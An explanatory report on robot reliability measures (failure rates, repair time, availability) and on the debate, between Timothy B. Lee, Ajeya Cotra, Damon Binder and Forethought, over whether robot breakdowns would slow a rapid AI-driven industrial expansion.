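# Robot reliability and fleet availability: can robots stay in working order well enough to multiply quickly?

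## What failure rate, repair time and availability measure

Robots break down, get stuck and wear out like other machines. Forecasters are now asking how much this matters because of a hypothesis called the industrial explosion, which holds that once AI can direct physical work, automated factories would build more robots and more automated factories, and physical output would grow far faster than it does today. The name comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the stock of robots and other productive machines would take about a year. A whole network of factories would replicate, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. Forethought also assumes that the robots work day and night, which it estimates would triple what a human worker produces.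 A broken robot produces nothing, and in a factory without people another robot has to find and fix the fault.

### Failures and interventions

The definition of failure is partly a choice. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer. It treats a catastrophic breakdown the same as a setting that has drifted slightly out of range and needs an unscheduled adjustment.

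Chip factories have worked with a stricter vocabulary since 1986, in a standard called SEMI E10. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, sets out its main terms. An assist is an unplanned stop after which an operator or a host computer restarts the machine and nobody replaces any part except consumables. Any other unplanned stop is a failure. Assists and failures together are interrupts, and because the counts add up, so do the rates:

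1 / (mean time between interrupts) = 1 / (mean time between assists) + 1 / (mean time between failures)

The machines that Weidman worked on had a specified 250 hours between failures. If such a machine also needed an assist every 10 hours, it would run for an average of 9.6 hours between interrupts. Someone would have to attend to it two or three times a day, even though the 250-hour figure would still be accurate.

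For robots, a more useful term is "intervention", which means a person pausing, resetting, freeing or taking over a robot, whether or not anything is broken. Taking the controls of a robot that is still moving counts as an intervention. An automatic restart by a host computer counts only as an assist. Interventions matter for the industrial explosion because a robot with no defect can still be stuck until a person comes, for example when its gripper is caught in a crate.

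### MTBF, MTTR and availability

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating hours of a group of machines divided by the number of failures in those hours. US military testing also customarily uses this estimate, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015). MTBF applies to machines that people repair and return to use. For parts that people discard after one failure, engineers use mean time to failure instead. *Mean operating time between failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) online vocabulary, Electropedia, makes this distinction explicit.

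Mean time to repair (MTTR), in the broad sense, is the average time from a failure until the machine works again, including detection, diagnosis and waiting for parts or a repairer. This matches Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015), which is measured from the instant of failure. SEMI E10 defines MTTR more narrowly, and Weidman explains that it includes the repair and the tests afterwards but not maintenance delays, which are counted in a separate "mean time to restore".

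The narrow and broad repair times can differ greatly. Say a robot stops at 2 a.m., a technician notices at 6 a.m., the spare part arrives 48 hours later, and the repair takes 3 hours. The narrow repair time is 3 hours and the broad one is 55. The repair labour, meaning the hours of work needed to fix the failure, is also about 3 hours if one technician does the job.

Availability is the share of the time wanted in which a machine is able to work. In the simplest model the machine alternates between running for one MTBF and standing still for one MTTR, so that

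A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If the robot that waited 55 hours fails every 500 operating hours, its availability is 500/555, or 90%. With the narrow repair time, it would be 99.4%. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the repair time raises it as much as doubling the time between failures. Fleet availability is the share of all robots in a fleet that can work at a given moment. For a large fleet of similar robots that fail independently, it settles at the availability of a single robot.

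The formula omits planned maintenance, which can reduce availability more than breakdowns do. Weidman gives a typical availability of about 90% for his company's machines and attributes roughly 7 of the 10 lost percentage points to scheduled work. The formula also ignores idleness. Electropedia's *up state* (2015) includes machines that lack some outside resource, so a robot counts as available even when it produces nothing because a neighbouring machine has stopped delivering parts.

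Two machines with the same availability can need very different support. A machine that runs for 90 minutes and then stops for 10 is available 90% of the time, and so is one that runs for 900 hours and then stops for 100. Over 1,000 hours, each loses 100 hours, but the first stops 600 times and the second stops once. The first machine needs someone nearby to deal with each stop, though a small stock of finished parts is enough to keep the next step supplied. The second needs attention only once, but no reasonable stock of parts covers four days, so its owner needs a spare machine or a quicker supply of components. Which is worse depends on whether labour or spare equipment is scarcer.

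### Why 100,000 hours is not eleven years

MTBF is the average operating time between failures, not the age at which a robot dies. Makers of industrial robots quote MTBFs of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, and the top figure equals a little over eleven years of continuous running. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, ridicules the claim that "a new robot will run up to 43 years before it fails". One can get 43 years by dividing 100,000 hours by about 2,300 working hours a year, roughly one shift a day.

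An MTBF expresses a failure rate, which need not have anything to do with how long a robot lasts. In an invented example, a maker runs 1,000 new robots for 1,000 hours each, about six weeks, and sees ten failures. A million hours divided by ten failures gives an MTBF of 100,000 hours. Because no robot ran for longer than six weeks, the test provides no information about gearboxes in their eighth year. The estimate is also imprecise. According to NIST, precision grows with the square root of the number of failures, regardless of how many machines are tested, so ten failures leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate.

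Over a longer period, the failure rate usually changes with age, following a curve shaped like a bathtub seen from the side. According to NIST's handbook, the rate starts high and falls for several weeks to a few months as early defects show up. It then stays roughly flat for most of the useful life and climbs at the end as materials wear out. The handbook reports the same shape for repairable machines. The curve is a rough sketch, though. Texas Instruments' glossary, *Reliability terminology*, says engineers rarely have enough data to calibrate one for a real product. Parts of the same robot may also follow different curves. Bearings wear out however well they are made, whereas mostly electronic equipment may never reach the wear-out phase, according to Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve*.

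ANSI/RIA's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992) calls for makers to check for early, or "infant mortality", failures before shipment. They run a 24-hour test that moves the axes one at a time and a 48-hour test that moves them together. The early failure period lasts weeks or months, so some of these failures will still occur after the robot reaches the customer. The standard does not cover mobile robots.

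Early failures would matter more in an industrial explosion than in an ordinary factory. If a stock of robots doubles every year and few retire, half of the robots are less than a year old and about 16% are less than three months old. Wear-out would matter less, at least until growth slowed.

MTBF calculations normally assume the flat part of the curve, where the chance of failing in the next hour is the same at any age. The share of robots that have not yet failed after t hours is then

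R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

With an MTBF of 100,000 hours and continuous running, about 8% of robots fail in the first year and half have failed by 69,000 hours. By 100,000 hours, 63% have failed at least once, if the failure rate stays constant for that long, which it may well not for bearings and cables. The same formula applies to the two machines with 90% availability. The one that stops every 90 minutes on average completes about one eight-hour shift in 200 without stopping, while the one that stops every 900 hours completes 99 in 100.

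For short jobs the assumption is reasonable. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, used it for two robots that had to complete six days of driving on Mars, six hours a day. With mean times to failure of 50,000 hours for the propulsion module and 40,000 for the computer and power module, they found a 99.7% chance that both robots would survive. Reaching 99.999% through better parts alone would require a mean time to failure of 13.8 million hours for each module. Although that equals 1,575 years, the figure describes only a very small chance of failure in each of the 36 hours of driving.

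Assuming a constant failure rate can mislead over longer periods. In a NIST example, the failure rate of car fuel pumps rises with age, and about 30% fail within 4,000 hours of use. A constant rate with the same average life, about 7,200 hours, would predict that 43% fail by then. It would overstate failures among young pumps and understate them among old ones. The usual calculation also assumes that a repaired machine is as good as new. The National Research Council considers it more plausible in many cases that replacing one of a machine's many parts leaves it about "as bad as old".

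### What a failure rate means for a fleet

A robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours fails about once every six weeks of continuous running. For a fleet, the expected number of failures is the total operating hours divided by the MTBF. A fleet of 10,000 such robots running continuously accumulates 10,000 robot-hours every hour, so it has about ten failures an hour, or 240 a day.

Repair time then determines how many robots are out of action. If each failure takes 10 hours to repair, about 100 robots are down at any moment and fleet availability is 99%. If it takes 100 hours, about 900 are down and availability falls to 91%. The repair labour could be the same in both cases. At four hours of work per failure, about 40 repairers, human or robotic, must be working at all times. Doubling the fleet doubles that number unless the MTBF rises or each repair takes less work.

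Ten failures an hour is an average. If failures are independent, the hourly count typically varies by about three in either direction, and roughly one hour in 37 brings 17 or more, so a repair crew sized for exactly ten would keep falling behind. Common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables many machines at once, don't follow this pattern. A faulty software update that stops 2,400 robots in a minute causes as many failures as ten ordinary days, far more than a crew of 40 could handle at once.

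### Why published figures are hard to compare

Two people can watch the same robot for a year and honestly publish mean times between failures (MTBFs) that differ by a factor of 200. Suppose the robot operates for 4,000 of the year's 8,760 hours and stops 200 times, twice because a part breaks and 198 times because it drops something, loses its position or jams.

| What counts as a failure | Hours per failure, operating time | Hours per failure, calendar time |
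|---|---|---|
| Broken parts only (2) | 2,000 | 4,380 |
| Every stop (200) | 20 | 44 |

These counting rules serve different purposes. A maker deciding how many spare motors to stock can reasonably count only broken parts, while someone planning a factory without people needs to count every stop. Researchers also differ on what to count. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), for example, included human failures when they classified failures collected from 15 mobile robots over three years.

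The hours counted also vary. IEC's *Mathematical expressions for reliability, availability, maintainability and maintenance support terms* (2016) distinguishes "mean time between failures" from "mean operating time between failures", although people shorten both to MTBF. SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* allows failures to be counted per hour, per machine cycle or per unit of work. It also lists four kinds of uptime, one of which covers only what depends on the supplier, so "95% availability" without further detail could refer to any of the four.

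The failure rate also depends on which equipment is counted as part of the robot. A robot cell is a fixed workstation made up of a robot, its tool, sensors, conveyors and fixtures, and the failure rates of its parts add up just as the rates of assists and failures do. If an arm with an MTBF of 100,000 hours works in a cell whose other equipment fails every 500 hours on average, the cell fails about every 498 hours, so the arm's MTBF, though correct, is almost irrelevant to output.

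Even when tests use identical counting rules, their results depend on the test conditions. The National Research Council writes that "there is no such thing as a single true mean time between failures", since loads, surroundings, maintenance and the machines themselves all vary. For this reason, *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) includes operating conditions in its version of mean time to failure. An MTBF from a clean test hall can be used for a building site only if someone has measured how dust, heavier loads and longer hours affect the failure rate.

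## The view that robots break too often to multiply quickly

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep growing its own population even if every human died. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calls this "self-sufficient AI". It would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair whatever broke in them. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

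These forecasts don't translate directly into a doubling time for robots. An industrial explosion could begin while people still did part of the work, and Lee also has doubts about robot hands and the unwritten knowledge of factory workers. But he describes energy efficiency, reliability and low repair costs as a "really huge thing" that today's humanoid robots lack.

### The elbow motor

Lee says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days of use. A human body, given food and rest, can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in all sorts of conditions. It also heals when cut, and Lee doesn't think anyone knows how to achieve that with ordinary manufacturing.

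Lee's example of a robot that would not pay for itself is one that works for a week, until a motor in its elbow grinds down and the owner has to send it back to the factory. If that robot runs day and night, its MTBF is 168 hours. If the trip and repair take another week, its availability is 50%. If someone could swap the same motor on the spot in four hours, availability would be 98%, though each robot would still need about 51 elbow motors and 200 hours of repair labour a year. The example is therefore as much about how easily a robot can be repaired as about how often it fails, and Lee repeatedly returns to "repairability".

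Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts doubling, but he is less willing to extrapolate other kinds of progress. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the characteristics of a human worker to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

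### Starship's delivery robots

Lee's main precedent is Starship, whose wheeled, box-shaped sidewalk robots deliver food at about four miles an hour. He visited them at George Mason University for *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*, a Full Stack Economics article from about 2022. One robot brought him a donut without trouble, and he saw many others cross streets unassisted. Starship then had 2,000 robots, up from 700 two years earlier, and Lee found its plans for rapid expansion credible.

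The fleet had just over 3,000 robots by June 2026, according to Starship Technologies (2026). It had been doubling about every 16 months before Lee's article, but grew by half in the roughly four years afterwards, a doubling time of about seven years.

Breakdowns may have caused some of the slowdown. Ryan Tuohy, Starship's chief commercial officer, told Lee that keeping a robot running 18 hours a day "is harder than it looks", because the company found out which parts were too weak only by driving the robots up and down hills. But the same article reports that Starship also had to get official approval, map the pavements, hire staff and sign up restaurants for each new campus. Lee told Cotra that he couldn't say exactly why Starship hadn't grown faster, but he guessed that the causes were a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human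 labour of maintaining them, and thin profit margins.

Starship has since decided to leave American campuses. In Food On Demand's *Starship CEO explains decision to halt U.S. university operations* (2026), its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, says that campus work is seasonal and depends on contracts, while grocery delivery runs all year. He does not cite reliability as a reason. He says a robot grocery delivery costs $3–4 less than a courier's and expects tenfold growth in two years. Starship is therefore good evidence that a robot can work well and still spread slowly. Because none of these accounts gives a failure rate, it is only weak evidence that breakdowns slowed the spread.

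### Why a thousand robots could manage and ten million might not

Lee concedes that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that break down once a week and "just constantly repair or replace them". But he thinks a modern civilisation needs far more, probably tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number.

At first sight, the size of the fleet shouldn't matter, because repair work grows in proportion to it. If each robot fails once a week and takes four hours to repair, every ten robots need about one full-time repairer, whether the fleet has a thousand robots or ten million.

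The difference is that a thousand robots can rely on an outside economy that makes elbow motors and trains technicians for other purposes, while ten million robots that are the whole economy have to supply both themselves. Lee doesn't say this explicitly, but it is the most natural reading of his concession.

He also argues that mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables all happen in scattered places. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines cannot. Repairers also have to be on site. A two-day wait for a repairer after each weekly failure would cut availability from 98% to 76%. An operator can avoid the wait by keeping repairers and parts at every site, but they will often be idle.

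Robots could do the repairs, but they would break down too. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, raises this problem for spacecraft that would copy themselves from asteroid material: "Replication must outrun degradation." He notes that a 1980 NASA study assumed a self-replicating system could make 90–96% of its own components, and that the missing few percent include precision bearings, sensors and semiconductors. A robot fleet would need some of these parts as spares. The comparison is limited because Marinko's probes must survive for tens of thousands of years without deliveries, while a factory on Earth can order bearings.

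Lee expects that for a long time it will be cheaper to pair a specialised machine that does 95–99% of a job with a person who does the rest, including fixing the machine when it breaks.

### What engineers say about reliability

Rodney Brooks has built robots for almost five decades and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), he proposes that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. After that, he writes, "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability."

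A robot that attempts one task a minute around the clock and succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about 1.4 times a day. If Brooks is right that each additional nine takes ten years, it would fail about once a week after a decade, at 99.99%, and about once every ten weeks after two decades. Many of these failures would need an intervention but no new part. Still, on Brooks's timeline, a forecast in which robots double every year depends on either today's demonstrations being further along than they look or the number of robots doubling ten times for each nine gained.

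Brooks's rule summarizes experience, and he gives no data for it. He argues that graduate students help the robot through demonstrations, whereas nobody is standing by on a customer's 8,354th attempt. Engineers then need years to find the failures and design them out. Larger fleets should reveal rare accidents sooner, but not faults that appear only after long use of the same machine.

Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, describes a fault of this kind in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026). After some time in the field, a few of the company's robots began to fall over when they crouched, though they worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing with use, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault appeared only after thousands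 of steps, and a technician who examined a standing robot would have found the cable connected.

Rapid growth would make such faults more damaging. If the stock of robots doubles every year and a design flaw takes a year of use to appear, the factories will have built at least as many again with the same flaw by the time the oldest affected robots start to fail. The failures would then spread through the fleet as each batch reached the same age. Agility's fault affected only a few robots, and its engineers found it.

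Robots can also overheat and have to stop even when nothing is broken. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, says that a year or two ago the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60, so it could work at most 8–14% of the time. After improvements, operators get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 of rest, or 33–60%. The G1 is a cheap robot, so more expensive humanoids may do better. Such a large improvement in so short a period is also some evidence against the idea that reliability always takes decades.

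Manufacturers make similar complaints. In R&D World, an executive at the contract manufacturer Jabil describes "a large gap in reliability between a demo and real, continuous operation". Electronics360's *Reliability is the defining challenge for the next generation of robotics* (2026) attributes the difficulty to loads that change with every task, and to wear, electronics, sensors and control software that affect one another. An engineer can estimate the life of a bearing fairly well under a steady load, but this is harder when the robot lifts boxes one day and pushes carts the next, or when a worn joint makes the controller work the motor harder.

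Brooks's own company, Robust.AI, recently deployed its hundredth warehouse robot. He says in A3's *Pets, Pragmatists, Pokemon Go* (2026), a newsletter from an automation trade association, that a company with that many robots needs a team ready around the clock and should expect calls at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. So far there has been one such call. The need for a team supports the sceptical view, but the single call counts against it. Weighing the two would require knowing how many people were on the team and how often they stepped in during the day.

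### Weak links

Economists make a related argument about production as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which output requires many tasks, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. They call the tasks "weak links" because the least productive ones hold down total output, however productive the others become.

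A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how well tasks can replace one another. At σ = 0 they cannot do so at all, and output is only as large as the weakest task allows. Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 1/2. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

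With σ = 1/2, the exponent is 1. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. If machines took over 95% of tasks and people permanently kept the other 5%, output would rise 20-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity in the tasks left to people falls further behind each year.

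Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Growth still reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest of the scenarios, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who expects at least 30%. If machines eventually do every task, the model produces explosive growth.

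The model leaves out breakdowns. A robot that spent half its time under repair would count as a less productive robot, and a factory could make up for it by using two, so frequent failure alone does not create a permanent weak link.

The case in which only people can do repairs does carry over. Repair is then a task that machines never take over, and the supply of repairers limits how many robots can run. If a million repairers each work 2,000 hours a year and each repair takes four hours, they can fix 500 million failures a year. That is enough to keep about 9.6 million robots running continuously if each fails every 168 operating hours on average, or 57 million if each fails every 1,000 hours. Building more robots would not raise these limits. That would take rarer failures, less repair labour per failure or more repairers.

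### Three claims to test

Lee says he would change his mind if humanoid robots improved faster than he expects in number, capability and, above all, cost and repairability. Cheap, reliable robots would impress him even if they had poor hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. His objection therefore depends largely on things people can measure. It also combines three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

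One claim is that robots fail often and will keep doing so for decades. Testing it requires data on how many hours robots doing paid work run between stops, with every intervention counted. How fast reliability improves matters as much as the current failure rate. A robot that fails weekly today but whose failure rate halves each year is a much smaller obstacle than one that improves at the pace Brooks describes.

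Another argument is that stops compound when robots do every step. In most factories today, a person can free a jammed gripper or carry parts past a broken machine. Without people to do this, one robot's failure might leave its neighbours idle, and a modest failure rate for each robot could become a large loss for the line. Measurements of single robots can't show whether this would happen, because an idle robot still counts as available.

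The last claim is that robots will keep needing human repairers. The relevant evidence is the share of repairs that robots complete without human help, from diagnosis to final test, and the hours of work the remaining repairs take. This claim matters most for growth because, if it is true, the number of human repairers limits the fleet, as in the calculation above. Otherwise, frequent failures still use up parts and robot labour, but the supply of repairers can grow along with the robots.

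## The view that downtime slows replication by a limited factor

Researchers who expect an industrial explosion worry less about breakdowns than Lee does because, by their estimates, a robot earns back its cost several times a year. If so, losing a third or even half of its working hours would slow growth but not stop it. None of these researchers set out to study breakdowns, so this conclusion has to come from how they estimate the doubling time.

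### Two routes to about a year

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly factories could reproduce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about 48% of its physical capital. If all of that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar think this would have only a small effect because ambitious builders have finished some faster. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect robots to cost less and think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh the remaining cost. AI management might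 also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would be worth six such workers, because working day and night would triple its output and being more productive than average would double it. It would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

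That price assumes that the cost of the robot maker's factories is spread over many years. If the cost is normally spread over ten years and the stock of robots doubles in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would raise the cost further. Neither problem matters much at a doubling time of two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human mental work now included in a robot's price. They give this method less weight than the first, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

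Continuous operation matters most in the payback calculation. Without the threefold gain it brings, the robot would take 15 months to pay for itself. If it worked day and night but lost half its hours to breakdowns, it would take ten months.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar payback time in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where a $100,000 humanoid earns a return of 200% a year. They add that outside investors would quickly put in money, so the stock of robots could at first grow faster than the robots' own earnings could fund. If breakdowns halved the return, it would still be about 100% a year, so investors would have good reason to keep buying robots.

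### How input-output tables give a growth rate

A robot can pay for itself quickly and still depend on steelworks and power plants that take longer to reproduce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, therefore calculates how fast the whole supply chain could grow. Binder explains the method in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

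The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Other tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. Binder assumes that nobody consumes anything, so all output has one of three uses: materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out capital, or new capital. The calculation then finds the mix of industries in which every industry can grow at the same rate, g:

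x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For every dollar of output, A gives the materials used, D the capital that needs replacing and K the capital the industry must hold. The solution is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate the economy can sustain with these production methods.

In an invented economy with a single industry, each dollar of yearly output uses 40 cents of materials and requires a dollar of capital, 10 cents of which wears out every year. That leaves 50 cents for new capital, so the economy grows at 50% a year. If it also needs 5 cents of robots for each dollar of output, and wear on the robots is negligible, growth falls to 0.50/1.05, or 48%. If robots become ten times as expensive, capital per dollar of output rises only from $1.05 to $1.50, and growth falls to 33%.

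Binder's version has 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that sells computing. At American plants' current operating hours, the economy doubles every 1.2 years, and longer hours would shorten that time. When Binder treats labour as free and repeats the calculation with coarser data for 16 rich countries, doubling times range from 1.0 to 1.8 years.

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for that, and Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

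### Why spare robots look cheap

Robots are a small part of the growing economy that Binder models. Construction takes 19.5% of output and machinery 17.1%, while robot manufacturing takes 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. The central case assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year, so about 10 cents spent on robots replaces a dollar of yearly physical labour.

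Binder also tests what happens if robots and computing both cost ten times as much. These are the results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* at current plant hours:

| Cost of robots and computing | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Central estimate | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Ten times the central estimate | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

A tenfold increase in the cost lowers the growth rate by about 40%, so Binder goes too far in writing that it would not affect the growth rate significantly. But the doubling time less than doubles, because most of the capital is still buildings, machine tools and power plants.

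A factory that needs two robots to keep one at work pays twice as much for robots. In Binder's figures, the doubling time grows by about five weeks each time the cost rises by the amount of the central estimate. If half of all robots were always under repair and spares took their places, the economy would take about five weeks longer to double. This is an overestimate because it also doubles spending on computing, which broken robots would not need, though it excludes the cost of repairs.

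Downtime slows growth much more if the factory stops while it waits for a robot. In the one-industry economy, buying twice as many robots reduces growth from 48% to 45%. If the buildings and machines also stand idle half the time, growth falls to 19%, since the same capital produces half as much while continuing to age. Robots cost little compared with the buildings and machines around them, so buying spares reduces growth much less than letting broken robots stop production.

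A robot also doesn't have to last long to pay for itself. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot earns back its price in 1,000 working hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Forethought's more expensive robot would need about 2,500 hours. Lee's robot with the bad elbow would earn about $5,000 in the week before its motor failed, so a $500 repair would take a tenth of that. If the owner had to scrap the robot instead, it would not come close to paying for itself. The argument for cheap spares therefore depends on repairs costing much less than a new robot.

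The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* goes further and argues that a fast-growing economy should use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of that time. Together with other changes in production methods, switching to shorter-lived machines lowers Binder's central estimate of the doubling time to four to eight months. Lee's comparison with a human body that works for 30 years matters less in such an economy. However, Binder models a shorter life as faster wear, not as more frequent stoppages. Robots that run well for three years and then wear out would suit this economy much better than robots that last 30 years but jam every hour.

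### People could do the early repairs

Binder also responds to the worry that some tasks will still need people. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects someone to have automated the last tasks by then.

By the same reasoning, the number of repairers can grow as robots multiply. With 20 times as many repairers, the earlier limit of 9.6 million robots that fail weekly would rise to about 190 million.

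Those people would need training or good instructions. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage before full automation in which AI directs human workers, monitoring them through cameras and microphones the workers wear and advising them in real time. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Lee accepts a similar idea. He told Cotra that AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. The workers would still have to be on site.

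### Cotra on control and self-repair

Cotra doubts that robots' bodies are the main obstacle. In her exchange with Lee, she says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but that these are not very useful yet. She leans towards blaming their AI, as she does for the long wait for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies useful, and the number of bodies factories could produce would matter most.

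Binder supports the same view with the history of remote control. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with two rigid fingers on a cable. These examples are good evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it. But they provide little evidence about whether the hardware can run unattended for months, since a human operator notices when a remote manipulator goes wrong.

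Better control could still improve reliability, because many interventions involve no broken part. If an AI worked out how to free a stuck gripper, for example, the robot would be delayed briefly instead of having to wait for help. The AI could also avoid movements that strain a weak joint, but better control could not restore a worn bearing.

Cotra's argument relies on repair to deal with worn parts. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says self-sufficient AI must maintain, repair and eventually replace its own machines. She gives the same ten-year forecast as in her exchange with Lee, and adds that it might happen within five years. She also doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

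Her definition does not require reliable robots. A population whose members broke down every week would qualify if it could repair or replace them quickly enough to keep growing. Robotic repair is one of the things that must work for her forecast to come true, and the definition is no evidence that it will. The forecast also covers more than robots, since she gives some weight to superintelligent AI inventing tiny, partly biological machines instead. It contains no doubling time, so she could be right about self-sufficiency even if the machines multiplied slowly.

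### The missing failure rate

None of these researchers models robot breakdowns directly. Their assumptions about working hours are the nearest thing to an estimate of availability. Taking a full-time human year as 2,000 hours, they work out as follows:

| Calculation | Robot's working hours per year | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's payback time | about 6,000 | 68% |
| Binder's growth model | about 8,000 | 91% |
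| Binder's payback time | 8,760 | 100% |

Forethought's threefold gain leaves almost a third of the year for charging, maintenance and repair. Davidson and Hadshar do not present this time as an allowance for downtime, and the threefold figure may come from counting three shifts in a day. Binder's six-week payback leaves no time for charging, maintenance or repair.

Downtime enters Binder's growth model through surveys of how much American plants produce and how much they could produce. Some of the survey figures allow for realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, but they come from plants where people clear the jams and repair the machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* states that robots can do maintenance and tool changes faster than human crews, but it does not measure this for any robot. It lists robot bodies, electricity and computing as the additional inputs for automation,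 with no separate entry for the parts and labour needed to repair the robots.

Binder's calculation also assumes that costs rise in proportion to the economy. That assumption matters because, in the model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), once robots make most new robots, their number can either keep accelerating or level off because of negative feedback. Breakdowns could cause such feedback if each additional robot were harder to keep running, for instance because human repairers had run out. With a constant failure rate and enough repairers, breakdowns would only slow growth.

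Even if downtime slows replication by only a limited factor, its effect adds to other slowdowns. When Binder includes more expensive mining and energy, construction delays and some consumption, growth falls from 0.56 to 0.23 a year if plants keep their current hours, so doubling takes about three years. Robot downtime that the plant surveys don't capture would lengthen that further.

### Where the two sides part

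Lee and Binder disagree first about how often robots stop working. Lee imagines a robot that fails after a week, while Binder imagines one that does the work of four people all year. Industrial arms in fenced cells have the longest reliability records, but mobile robots in less controlled places and humanoids in long work trials are closer to what a fully automated economy would need.

Another disagreement is whether one stopped robot leaves others idle. If it does, cheap spares help only if they can take over before the line runs out of parts. Self-diagnosis could give operators time to act before a failure. Some robots would still break, and Cotra's forecast requires other robots to repair them, whereas Lee expects people to keep doing much of this work. Any working time still lost would lengthen the doubling time, and the two sides differ on whether the delay would be months or decades.

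## How often industrial robot arms and their work cells stop

Industrial arms have the longest service records of any robots. They work bolted to the floor, usually behind a fence, while conveyors and fixtures bring the parts to them. The arm seldom breaks under these conditions, but the cell around it can stop many times a day, and a person usually has to restart it.

### How often the arm breaks

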